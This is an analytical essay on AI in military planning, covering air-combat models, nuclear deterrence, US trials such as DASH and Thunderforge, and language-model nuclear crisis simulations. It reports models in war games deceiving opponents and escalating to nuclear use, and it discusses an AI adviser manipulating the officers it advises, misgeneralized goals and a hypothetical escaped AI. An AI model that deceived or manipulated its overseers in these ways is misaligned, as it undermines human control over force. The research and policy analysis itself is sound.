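The model also leaves out planning, so it can be used to estimate roughly what planning is worth. If the fighters caught the drones in two separate groups of 475, they would win both battles and have about 200 aircraft left. Doing as well against the whole swarm at once would take 374 fighters, so a plan that divided the enemy would be worth about 74 extra fighters, a quarter of the force. That would change the winner here, but only because the sides were nearly equal. The fighters would lose to 2,000 drones even with this plan.

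Burdette and colleagues conclude that AI favours quantity. Robotic aircraft need no pilots, cockpits or ejection seats, and an air force can store them for years like missiles. They estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. Under the square law, outnumbering an enemy 4.7 to 1 outweighs any advantage in quality below about 22 to 1.

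On hiding and finding, they expect AI to increase the fog of war. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. The software would also let the enemy see some real forces, to confuse it further. In the Second World War, deceptions on this scale often depended on talented amateurs. A machine could run them continuously and randomise them properly, which a general may be reluctant to do.

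One of their reasons is that combining data from many sensors into a single picture is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But computers often find good answers to NP-hard problems in practice, so this reason is weaker than it sounds. A simpler and better reason is that even a superintelligence cannot analyse information it does not have. Amodei could still reply that a hider would need a very good AI to fool a superhuman finder.

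Burdette and colleagues expect armed forces to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, rather than move to a single brilliant machine general or to swarms that decide everything for themselves. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not, and AI would make both more capable without removing that difference. But the case for local decisions would be much weaker if units could send everything they saw to headquarters instantly and securely, so an enemy would put great effort into jamming those communications.

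AI could eventually help the defender in cyber conflict. An attacker needs only one flaw in millions of lines of code, but AI might write code with far fewer flaws. *AI in Cyber Conflict* also expects opportunities for attackers in the short term and an advantage for defenders in the long term. However, a defender's own AI would be a new target, since an enemy who took control of it could reach the entire network. Timing matters most for the strategic-actor model, because a state that gained a superhuman hacker while its rival still ran old software would have its best opportunity at the start.

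Burdette and colleagues accept something close to the strategic-actor model's premise and then ask how many aircraft each side has and where it can hide them. Few other studies combine such a strong assumption about AI with ordinary military analysis. Horowitz's 2018 article doesn't make that assumption, while *AI 2027* does but leaves out the military analysis. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, also takes AGI seriously, but it deals with how Washington and Beijing might gain or lose power in general.

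Their conclusion seems closer to the enabler model. They recommend that the US military use AI to support mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience, and they think the advantage might go to whichever side manages the transition best, even if the other side has better algorithms. But they ask which ways of fighting become better when intelligence is plentiful, whereas Amodei worries about a war in which only one side has it. If only the finder had a superhuman AI, their conclusion about the fog of war would be much less secure.

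### What a victory would buy

The last limits Weisiger describes apply even to a planner that wins its battles, and the most important is nuclear retaliation. He finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational government attempting a disarming strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop.

A short calculation supports him. Suppose a rival has 200 nuclear weapons, and a surprise attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one.

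Amodei holds that nuclear deterrence may not be safe from powerful AI. The calculation understates his case by treating the weapons as 200 separate targets, when they share warning sensors, communications and a small number of people who can order their use. A planner looking for a strategy outside the assumed rules would look at these shared systems and people. Dumbacher warns that if militaries used AGI to analyse early-warning data, its opaque methods could cause a nuclear crisis, and an enemy could try to exploit the reliance on AGI.

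Weisiger doubts that any propaganda could persuade policymakers or soldiers to act against their core interests. He adds that people who suspected an AI was behind a message would probably resist it more fiercely. This is a reasonable response to the claim that AI could talk a country into surrender, but it does not address a deception that only had to convince a few officers for half an hour that no missiles were coming.

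Whether AI can find and destroy hidden weapons depends partly on physics. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI's effect on nuclear retaliation matters more than its effect on economies or conventional forces. They think AI could improve targeting, but that physics and countermeasures would severely limit the improvement. Weisiger and Amodei mostly disagree about whether hiding will remain easier than finding, which Weisiger assumes and Amodei questions. RAND's finding on deception favours Weisiger, as does Fearon's point that nobody could test a disarming strike beforehand. A cautious government would probably not attack, even on a superhuman planner's advice, but Amodei is right that this is less certain than it used to be.

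A good strategist could also achieve a lot despite nuclear weapons. Weisiger says they protect a state's core interests, but great powers quarrel over many other things. A "virtual Bismarck" could win a series of disputes over trade, bases and allies, none of them worth a nuclear war to the loser. After twenty years, these wins might amount to something like dominance.

The other limit is political. Weisiger points out that the United States could not impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan or Iraq, even though it did not lack military power. Nuclear powers have often struggled in wars against countries without nuclear weapons.

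The American war against Iran in 2026 gives some recent evidence. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven software, in Operation Epic Fury. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, holds that strategic air power failed there yet again, even with AI's help. If he is right that it has failed repeatedly, the fault may lie in what governments expect of bombing, and better planning cannot help much if an air campaign is the wrong method.

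But choosing the method is also part of strategy. A superhuman strategist might have told Washington in 2003 that it could defeat Iraq's army and still fail, and advised it to aim for less or not to invade at all. In a CSET report, Lohn similarly writes that an advantage needs a "theory of victory", an account of how it will lead to success despite what the enemy does. Weisiger's political examples show that winning battles is often not enough. Strategic skill could still be valuable, provided the government listens, because avoiding one disastrous war could be worth more than winning several battles.

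### Prediction and judgment

A planner can recommend an aim only if it has information about what its government values. Goldfarb and Lindsay base their account of military AI on this point in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They divide a decision into four parts, which Georgia Tech's summary lists as data about a situation, prediction from those data, judgment about the best way to act given one's goals and values, and action.

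*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, uses the example of an umbrella to explain the difference between prediction and judgment. An AI may predict whether it will rain, but a person must decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying an umbrella.

Economists expect that when the price of something falls, the things people use with it become more valuable. Machine learning has lowered the price of prediction, so good data and clear judgment should now be worth more. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that both are often missing in war. They therefore expect wars fought with AI to involve uncertainty, organisational friction and constant controversy, and they think AI makes people more important in war.

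Suppose an AI compares two plans for taking a city. The bolder plan has a 70 per cent chance of success and would lose 2,000 soldiers' lives. The safer one has a 50 per cent chance and would lose 500. If the government considers the city worth *V* soldiers' lives, the bolder plan is better when 0.7*V* − 2,000 is greater than 0.5*V* − 500, or when *V* is above 7,500. The AI can supply every number except *V*. As its estimates improve, the choice depends even more clearly on how much the government wants the city.

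When Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote, most military AI classified images or made forecasts. Models now work on long tasks by themselves, setting intermediate goals, weighing them against each other and changing their plans when something fails. Translating a 500,000-line program requires many choices about what matters, such as whether to sacrifice speed for clarity, and models make them without a person approving each one. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, describe an AI system that worked on courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. Any course of action involves judgments about which risks are acceptable, so machines already do some of the work that Goldfarb and Lindsay assigned to people.

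An AI can often predict a person's judgment. If it had watched someone take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain was above 40 per cent, it would not need to ask whether they wanted one. It could also learn how much fuel a commander likes to keep in reserve. According to an essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank, the line between machine prediction and human judgment is likely to become increasingly blurred.

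The method works less well for rare decisions. A government may decide only once in a generation whether to risk a great war for an ally, and its members may disagree or change their minds as the danger grows. An AI could argue persuasively for a particular *V*, but it would have few past decisions from which to infer what that government wanted.

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, which also rejects the idea of AGI, Lindsay (2025) argues that judgment remains as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age. This is no longer true of everyday military choices, but it is more defensible for the aims of a war, where the need for human judgment limits how much a faster planner can help. If ministers need four days to decide what they are willing to risk and their staff needs ten days to plan, cutting the planning to a minute shortens the process from fourteen days to about four.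 A better AI would then save more time only if it helped the ministers themselves.

A superhuman planner could show leaders how many lives and how much money each of their aims would probably take, and where those aims conflicted. Leaders who learned before an invasion that they could not have both a quick withdrawal and a friendly government might choose a different war or decide not to fight.

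## What AI planning systems can do now

Nobody has yet built the superhuman planner that Weisiger and Amodei disagree about. But the US armed forces use AI for parts of their planning, and researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how the models behave in a crisis. Most of the results concern short tasks. They are much better evidence of how quickly AI can produce a plan than of how good a strategist it would be.

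### From a mission to a course of action

Suppose a brigade is ordered to capture two bridges over a river by dawn on Thursday. The US Army teaches its staffs to handle such an order in seven steps. Four American systems help with some of these steps, or are meant to: the tools the Air Force tried at Nellis in 2025; Thunderforge, a planning project for major headquarters; Agent Network, which turns intelligence into options for commanders; and Maven, the targeting software.

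| Step | What the staff does about the bridges | What AI does so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive the mission | Collects the order, maps and reports, and divides up the time before Thursday | Chatbots help with the documents |
| 2. Analyse the mission | Works out what the order requires, such as clearing mines from the road, and what the enemy might do | Thunderforge speeds up human teams |
| 3. Develop courses of action | Proposes two or three, such as attacking both bridges at once or faking an attack on one | The Nellis tools and Agent Network generate options |
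| 4. War-game them | One officer plays the enemy and answers each move | Thunderforge's makers intend AI to do this |
| 5. Compare them | Weighs speed, risk and expected losses | Maven compares weapons for a single strike |
| 6. Choose one | The commander decides | Nothing |
| 7. Write the orders | Tells each unit what to do and when | Thunderforge's makers intend AI to help with drafting |

Each section of the staff keeps a running estimate, its current judgement of one subject, such as fuel or the enemy's strength. Richards and Arrington call this the basic unit of staff work and think AI could take over much of the effort it requires.

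A brigade might go through all seven steps in a day. Plans for a whole campaign take far longer. The Washington Times (2026) quotes two advocates of military AI who say that American operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. Hochfellner explains in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (2026) that planners at that level must turn a government's aims into tactical actions and work with civilian agencies and other outsiders. He thinks AI can increasingly support this work and even emulate parts of it, but warns against relying on it uncritically. The most impressive measured results so far come from much smaller problems.

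### The Nellis trial

The best-known figures come from DASH 3, the last of three Air Force experiments in 2025. A squadron from Nellis Air Force Base hosted it at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's account for the Air Force, reports that six companies and one Air Force team brought planning tools, which American, Canadian and British operators used in a simulated war. The task was to produce "battle courses of action", such as a long-range strike or a plan for moving aircraft to another base. A bomber, for instance, might approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences.

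The tools produced courses of action in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, time and routes. People typically needed about 19 minutes. The best tool's solutions were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent for the human teams. (The Air Force also describes the tools as up to 90 per cent faster, which would mean about two minutes instead of one. The difference hardly matters.)

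The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because 97 per cent is the best score among seven tools, while 48 per cent describes human performance in general. If all seven tools had a true rate of 85 per cent and each submitted 30 plans, the highest score would be about 94 per cent by chance. Luck of this size could not produce a gap of 49 points. But Henley does not report the other tools' scores, the number of plans or who judged them.

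Richards and Arrington add two limits that are missing from the Air Force's account. The company behind the best tool had already put the data into a consistent form, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before giving its software the problem. A headquarters at war would have to do this itself, with data that kept changing. The trial was also a two-week sprint, far short of a full deployment.

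One of the operators, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, arrived sceptical but came to see the tools as a good starting point, and praised some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions". Her figure is compatible with the 97 per cent, since a plan can be feasible and still need an experienced planner to finish it.

"Viable" is a modest standard. Richards and Arrington explain that a viable plan is one that could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. A computer can check these constraints by calculation, so one would expect it to beat people who have 19 minutes on this measure. A fully viable plan could still be exactly what the enemy expected. The simulation also did not fully include the weather, so human operators had to add airfield closures and delays by hand.

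In the previous experiment, DASH-2, AI tools wrote ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes, which makes the AI 400 times faster per plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that a general admitted some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software as about as accurate as people. Both descriptions can be true if the human plans also had many faults, as the 48 per cent in DASH 3 suggests.

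Two companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to review the 300 for a single problem. Choosing between plans then takes longer than writing them, and subtle errors slow the choice further. However, the Air Force estimates that changing a single algorithm would have raised one tool's validity from 70 per cent to more than 90, an improvement few human staffs could match between one exercise and the next.

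### Tracing Thunderforge's 36 per cent

Thunderforge is meant to handle larger plans. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, runs it with Scale AI. Scale AI names Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril as partners, and the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe as the first users. When the project began, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it would automate many staff processes, help draft plans and run AI war games of alternative courses of action.

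Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on the news site Defense One, advertises a 36 per cent saving in "strategic and operational planning time". The test behind this figure seems to have been narrower. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising a Breaking Defense item about the company's e-book, attributes the figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", in which planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster and their work was as good as that of control groups or better. Neither the advertisement nor the digest names the organisation or gives the number of teams.

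Mission analysis is the second of the seven steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a staff spends three days of a ten-day planning cycle on it. As Amdahl's law predicts, saving 36 per cent of those three days shortens the cycle by about one day, or 11 per cent. The advertised saving would apply to the whole cycle only if AI saved the same share of time on the rest of the staff's work.

AI might help more with some steps. The same digest reports that AI agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, where specialists traditionally need weeks of coding. That would be a far larger saving than 36 per cent, but the digest mentions no independent test of this claim. Scale AI also describes a future product, agents that "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight.

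Although it is unclear who ran the mission-analysis test, it was better designed than the Nellis trial because it had control groups and assessed the quality of whole teams' work. It also found a much smaller speedup, though for a different task. Thunderforge made teams of people about a third faster, while the DASH-2 tools wrote plans hundreds of times faster than people did.

### Agent Network and the unchanged office

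The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, unveiled Agent Network on 25 June 2026. MeriTalk, a technology news site, describes it as the second of seven "pace-setting projects" under the department's AI strategy. The network's agents work under human supervision and are supposed to help with operational planning and "predictive targeting". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners.

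*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes agents that scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options "within seconds". People still select the targets. Speed is easy to promise at a launch. Data on how many options commanders accepted, and how many of those they later regretted, would be more useful.

Maven is a more established system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user picks a target that AI has detected and compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. This covers most of the steps from developing options to issuing orders for a single strike, but someone still has to decide what the thousands of strikes in a campaign are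 meant to achieve.

Little of this has reached the Pentagon's offices. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, writes that the officers who do its daily staff work have essentially the same duties as their predecessors in 1996 or 1956. They make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate with other offices. Canter, who has done this job at the Pentagon, at the White House and in the intelligence community, divides it into five stages: receiving a task, assigning it, analyzing it, finishing the product and following up on the decision. He believes that AI could do much of the work.

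His account does not contradict the others, because an office in Washington differs from a command preparing for war, a distinction Richards and Arrington also make. The contrast may also reflect what superiors expect. Richards and Arrington report that the department added a version of ChatGPT to its AI platform in August 2026, a month before Canter's essay appeared. Staff officers could have the latest model and still spend the day on briefings because their superiors want them.

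Canter also warns against automating unevenly. If the intelligence section updates its estimate every minute and the supply section once a day, the commander's plan can be only as current as the supply figures. He thinks the technical tools already exist but agencies lack shared ideas about how to use them. The enabler model predicts this kind of adoption lag.

Richards and Arrington would go further and redesign the headquarters. They want to use AI to shrink the part that produces information, while leaving largely intact the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. They want the Pentagon to test this in one headquarters. A smaller staff would be easier to hide and move, but it would cope less well with a cut network link or the loss of a section chief.

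### Language models in simulated crises

None of these trials had an enemy who seriously fought back. The best evidence on planning against such an enemy comes from simulated crises, in which researchers ask language models to lead a country. In the most detailed recent example, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Eighteen of the games were between different models, and three were between copies of the same model.

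On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell.

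| Model | Wins over rivals, no deadline | Wins over rivals, with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing badly.

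The models could deceive. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. Once the crisis became nuclear, it usually went further than it had signalled. Its opponents could see this record but still failed to adjust.

The models were also fairly good at forecasting each other's moves until one of them changed strategy. In one 12-turn game, Claude had a commanding lead in territory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won. Gemini lost twice to GPT-5.2 in a similar way. In one of those games, it wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but it forecast only another threat. Failing to anticipate a change in strategy is a serious weakness in a war planner, though an experienced human leader might have made the same mistake.

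GPT-5.2's striking reversal under deadlines comes from a small sample. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3 per cent chance of all six of its wins falling in the deadline games. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

A win in this game is also a poor measure of strategy, because a model could win even after both sides had used nuclear weapons, an outcome few governments would consider a success. The tournament had no human players, so it can rank the three models only against each other.

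In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a very different result. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a bitter border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

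League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives in the game rather than the models' dispositions. They do not claim to have shown this, because they ran each version only a few times and changed two things at once compared with Payne. If they are right, that would be only partly reassuring, because every military mission gives the planner an objective.

### How stable is the advice?

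*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tests single decisions instead of whole games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by changing which country was deciding and adding sentences about the danger. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

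In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of cases, and it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

These rates conflict less with Payne's 95 per cent than they seem to. His two-player games averaged about 16 turns, so each offered about 31 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If each decision independently had a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the difference presumably comes from game design, model versions and the way one side's escalation provokes the other's.

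Inconsistency is the more worrying result for anyone who wants to use a model as an adviser. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, so a commander who asked the same question five times would usually get at least two different answers. Some of this variation comes from randomness in how language models produce text, and Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options. Human experts disagree too, and the benchmark has no human group for comparison. But the models' variation is accidental, unlike that of good players, who randomise their moves on purpose and with carefully chosen odds.

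Details that should not matter can also change a model's recommendation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the last round of a struggle over an invented resource. Each model received the same history of nine earlier rounds, and only the language of the prompt varied. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

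A model's choices also depend on which country it plays, though there may be good reasons for that. Seven of the eight models in the benchmark chose nuclear options most often when they played North Korea. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of seven models over 400 geopolitical scenarios, in which the models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

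### Comparisons with human players

Few of these studies compare models with human experts. The main exception is a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis scenario. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and could not meaningfully account for differences between opponents. Models have improved so much since then that all three findings need retesting.

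In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate planning program, played 40 games of Diplomacy against people in an online league. It finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Diplomacy players form alliances and betray them, and the game rewards many of the skills of a statesman, such as judging whom to trust. It also has a small map, simple rules and a clear winner, which allowed Cicero's planning program to learn by playing against itself.

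War games with realistic weapons are harder to learn from in this way. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested a language model as a war-game player and judged its strategic reasoning to be at "an early developmental stage", though that result is old by the field's standards. *IFPV* (2026) reports that many earlier systems can check only whether a plan sounds plausible. In its newer prototype, language models draft the plan and a simulated enemy tries to defeat it as it unfolds, with rules for movement, weapon range, suppression and the luck of each shot. Human staffs do something similar when one officer plays the enemy.

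### Forecasting as a test of judgement

ForecastBench, a non-military benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides some evidence about AI models' general judgement. It compares them with human "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* presents new results suggesting that the best models have probably matched the superforecasters. It responds to a blog post in which Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, claimed that AI superforecasters had arrived.

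AI forecasting matters for planning because a staff has to predict many things, from the condition of a road to the loyalty of an ally. But most forecasting questions are about people and events that do not respond to the forecast, such as a carmaker's deliveries. An enemy who learned what a planner expected, however, would do something else.

### How each model explains the results

Someone who holds the enabler model would see this as typical of a general-purpose technology. AI does single steps very quickly, but the process around them changes slowly, and people still have to clean the data first and check the plans afterwards. Human teams with Thunderforge gained about a third on one step, and the action officers in Canter's essay seem to have gained almost nothing. On this view, military staffs are at the stage factories had reached when they installed their first electric motors.

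Those who see AI as a potential strategic actor can read the same results as early measurements of a fast-improving technology. The companies at Nellis had two weeks to adapt their tools, and Payne's models are already out of date. The best models have probably caught up with outstanding human forecasters, and this did not require reorganising an army. The slowness of offices shows that people have not yet handed the work over to AI, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could do it.

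Each model is best supported by its own kind of evidence. The staff trials and Canter's account support the enabler model's claims about organisations. The forecasting results count against any assumption that good judgement about world events will remain a human speciality for decades. They do not show that AI is becoming a superhuman strategist, since matching good forecasters does not mean far surpassing them. Payne's tournament does not show this either, because it compares three AI models at one point in time and does not test whether newer ones play better.

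### A long campaign against an adapting enemy

No published trial has put an AI in charge of a long campaign against capable people who adapt to it. Both models depend on what would happen in such a trial. The closest existing tests each leave out something essential. The plans at Nellis took less than a minute to produce and faced no enemy that could learn, Payne's leaders had no supply lines to manage, and nobody was trying to mislead the forecasting bots.

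Scores for single plans do not show how well a staff or a machine would run a campaign. If a campaign needs 30 plans in a row and each is 97 per cent likely to be workable, the chance that all 30 are workable is 40 per cent. For a staff whose plans are each 48 per cent likely to be workable, the chance is practically zero. Yet human staffs do complete campaigns, because they notice when a plan is failing and change it. This ability may matter more than a better first plan, but the Air Force has not published a measurement of it for people or machines.

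A realistic test would also need a realistic simulated war, because two AIs might otherwise become very good at beating each other in a war that could never happen. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said on 30 November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" into war games, even for American forces. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Niewood hopes AI versions of commanders and operators will help, and that he plans to use AI to develop courses of action for both sides. China has not recently fought a major war that Americans could observe, so it will be hard to check whether an AI playing a Chinese commander behaves like one.

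The US Marine Corps is about to provide better evidence by running an online tournament between an AI and people from the armed forces, the government and defence companies. The tournament, described in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026), is due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. The two sides will fight with simulated drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The AI comes from Strategy Robot, a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm, one of the creators of the poker program Libratus. According to the Marine Corps, the AI is unscripted and adjusts its strategy during the game. Afterwards, a language model will help the human players work out what they did wrong.

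If the AI won most of these games, that would be the first strong public evidence that a machine can outplay military professionals at something like operational planning. The outcome might still depend on how long the human players had to study the AI. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a superhuman Go program in 14 games out of 15. He used a weakness that researchers had found by training another program to play against the Go program. A good trial would let the losing team study the game records for a month and then play again with a new plan.

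## Planning ability, permission to act and independent goals

The term "strategic actor" combines three properties: the ability to plan a campaign, permission to carry out the plan, and goals that no human gave. An armed force grants permission through delegation, letting an AI system act without a human approving each step. If the Marine Corps's AI beats its human opponents this winter, the win will show that it can plan, but not that anyone would let it command real ships or that it has any goal beyond winning the game.

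Each property can occur without the other two:

| Case | Can plan a campaign | May use force without approval of each step | Has a goal no human gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superhuman planning adviser (hypothetical) | Yes | No | No |
| The Israeli Harpy drone, from the early 1990s | No | Yes | No |
| A program trained on the video game CoinRun | No | No | Yes |
| An escaped superhuman AI (hypothetical) | Yes | No | Yes |

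The Harpy drone finds enemy radars and attacks them by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* contrasts it with the Altius, a much newer American drone that can find and track targets and coordinate with other drones. The chief executive of the Altius's maker said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. The Harpy therefore has more permission to act, even though it is the simpler drone.

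In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through an obstacle course to reach a coin. Researchers trained a program on courses where the coin was always at the far right end, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the course, because it had learned to run to the right.

### Superhuman planning as a service

The engineer Eric Drexler has made the fullest case that superhuman planning could arrive without an independent planner. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, with no single agent behind them. In a talk of the same title, published by EA Global (2018), he said that agents "are not central, they are products". One service might translate documents and another design aircraft, while others developed new services, including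 better AI. Drexler accepts that automated AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, but thinks it could happen without any machine improving itself.

His main example of planning is engineering design. One program discusses with the client what to build, and a second turns the answers into a formal specification. Others generate, simulate and score designs, and people choose from the best. A campaign planner could work similarly, with separate programs to estimate the enemy's position, propose operations, play the enemy and check fuel supplies. Together they might plan better than any general, though none of them would have the goal of winning the war.

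An adviser with no authority might still get its way by manipulating the people it advises. Drexler proposes changing how developers score it. Suppose a cautious plan has a 60 per cent chance of success and a bold one 50 per cent, but a general would accept the cautious plan only 50 per cent of the time and the bold one 90 per cent. If developers reward the adviser for victories, it does better by offering the bold plan, which leads to victory 45 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the cautious one. If they instead score each plan by how well it would work once accepted, the cautious plan scores higher and the adviser gains nothing from persuasion.

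The arithmetic is correct, but Drexler concedes that competition could favour advisers whose advice is appealing rather than good. Companies already train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which tend to reward answers that people are likely to accept.

Competition could also reward armed forces for connecting their AI programs. Whenever an officer has to carry results from one program to the next, the delay leaves the plan more out of date. An armed force that connected the programs and let them order the next reconnaissance flight could replan faster than one that did not. It would then have a system that pursues an aim through many steps, which is roughly what people mean by an agent.

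Defence companies are promoting this idea. Just Security quotes Scale AI's description of "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions", and the Pentagon now has its Agent Network. But Just Security also warns that contractors use whatever terms win contracts, so calling a product an "agent" proves little about the product.

Language models have made it easier to combine AI services. Drexler expected many specialised components, but one model can now translate, write code and draft a plan, and it takes fairly little extra software to turn that model into an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence: LLMs + 4 years*, written after GPT-4, he still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That is still a reasonable description of how companies sell AI, but it fits less well with how they build it.

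Drexler's account allows for agents, because services that could do anything could also build one. He expects that by then defenders would have superhuman advice and security services of their own, so no new agent would have Bostrom's "superpowers", which depend on rivals being much weaker. Joining services together does not create independent goals. If a colonel orders an agent to capture two bridges, the colonel has given it both its permission to act and its goal.

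### How much permission armed forces give now

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers of weapons with autonomous functions must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. The directive exempts from these approvals some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, where waiting for a person could be fatal.

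Nobody has defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Horowitz, the enabler model's best-known advocate, led the 2023 revision. He told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon releases long awaited refresh policy autonomy weapon systems*.

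The directive's exclusions matter more than its rules for the strategic-actor model. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. A planning system that fired no weapons might fall outside it, even if officers followed all its advice. According to Just Security, it is unclear where "agentic warfare" would fall under the directive.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption, but also for AI that people can steer and control and that respects the chain of command. It also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or change it without government approval. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary,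 Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rushed update that shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment.

Congress may set its own limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would make human judgment and the review process legal requirements. It would also require that operators be able to intervene and that systems record how they selected targets. The draft forbids using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI and autonomous weapons. Much of the protection would depend on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

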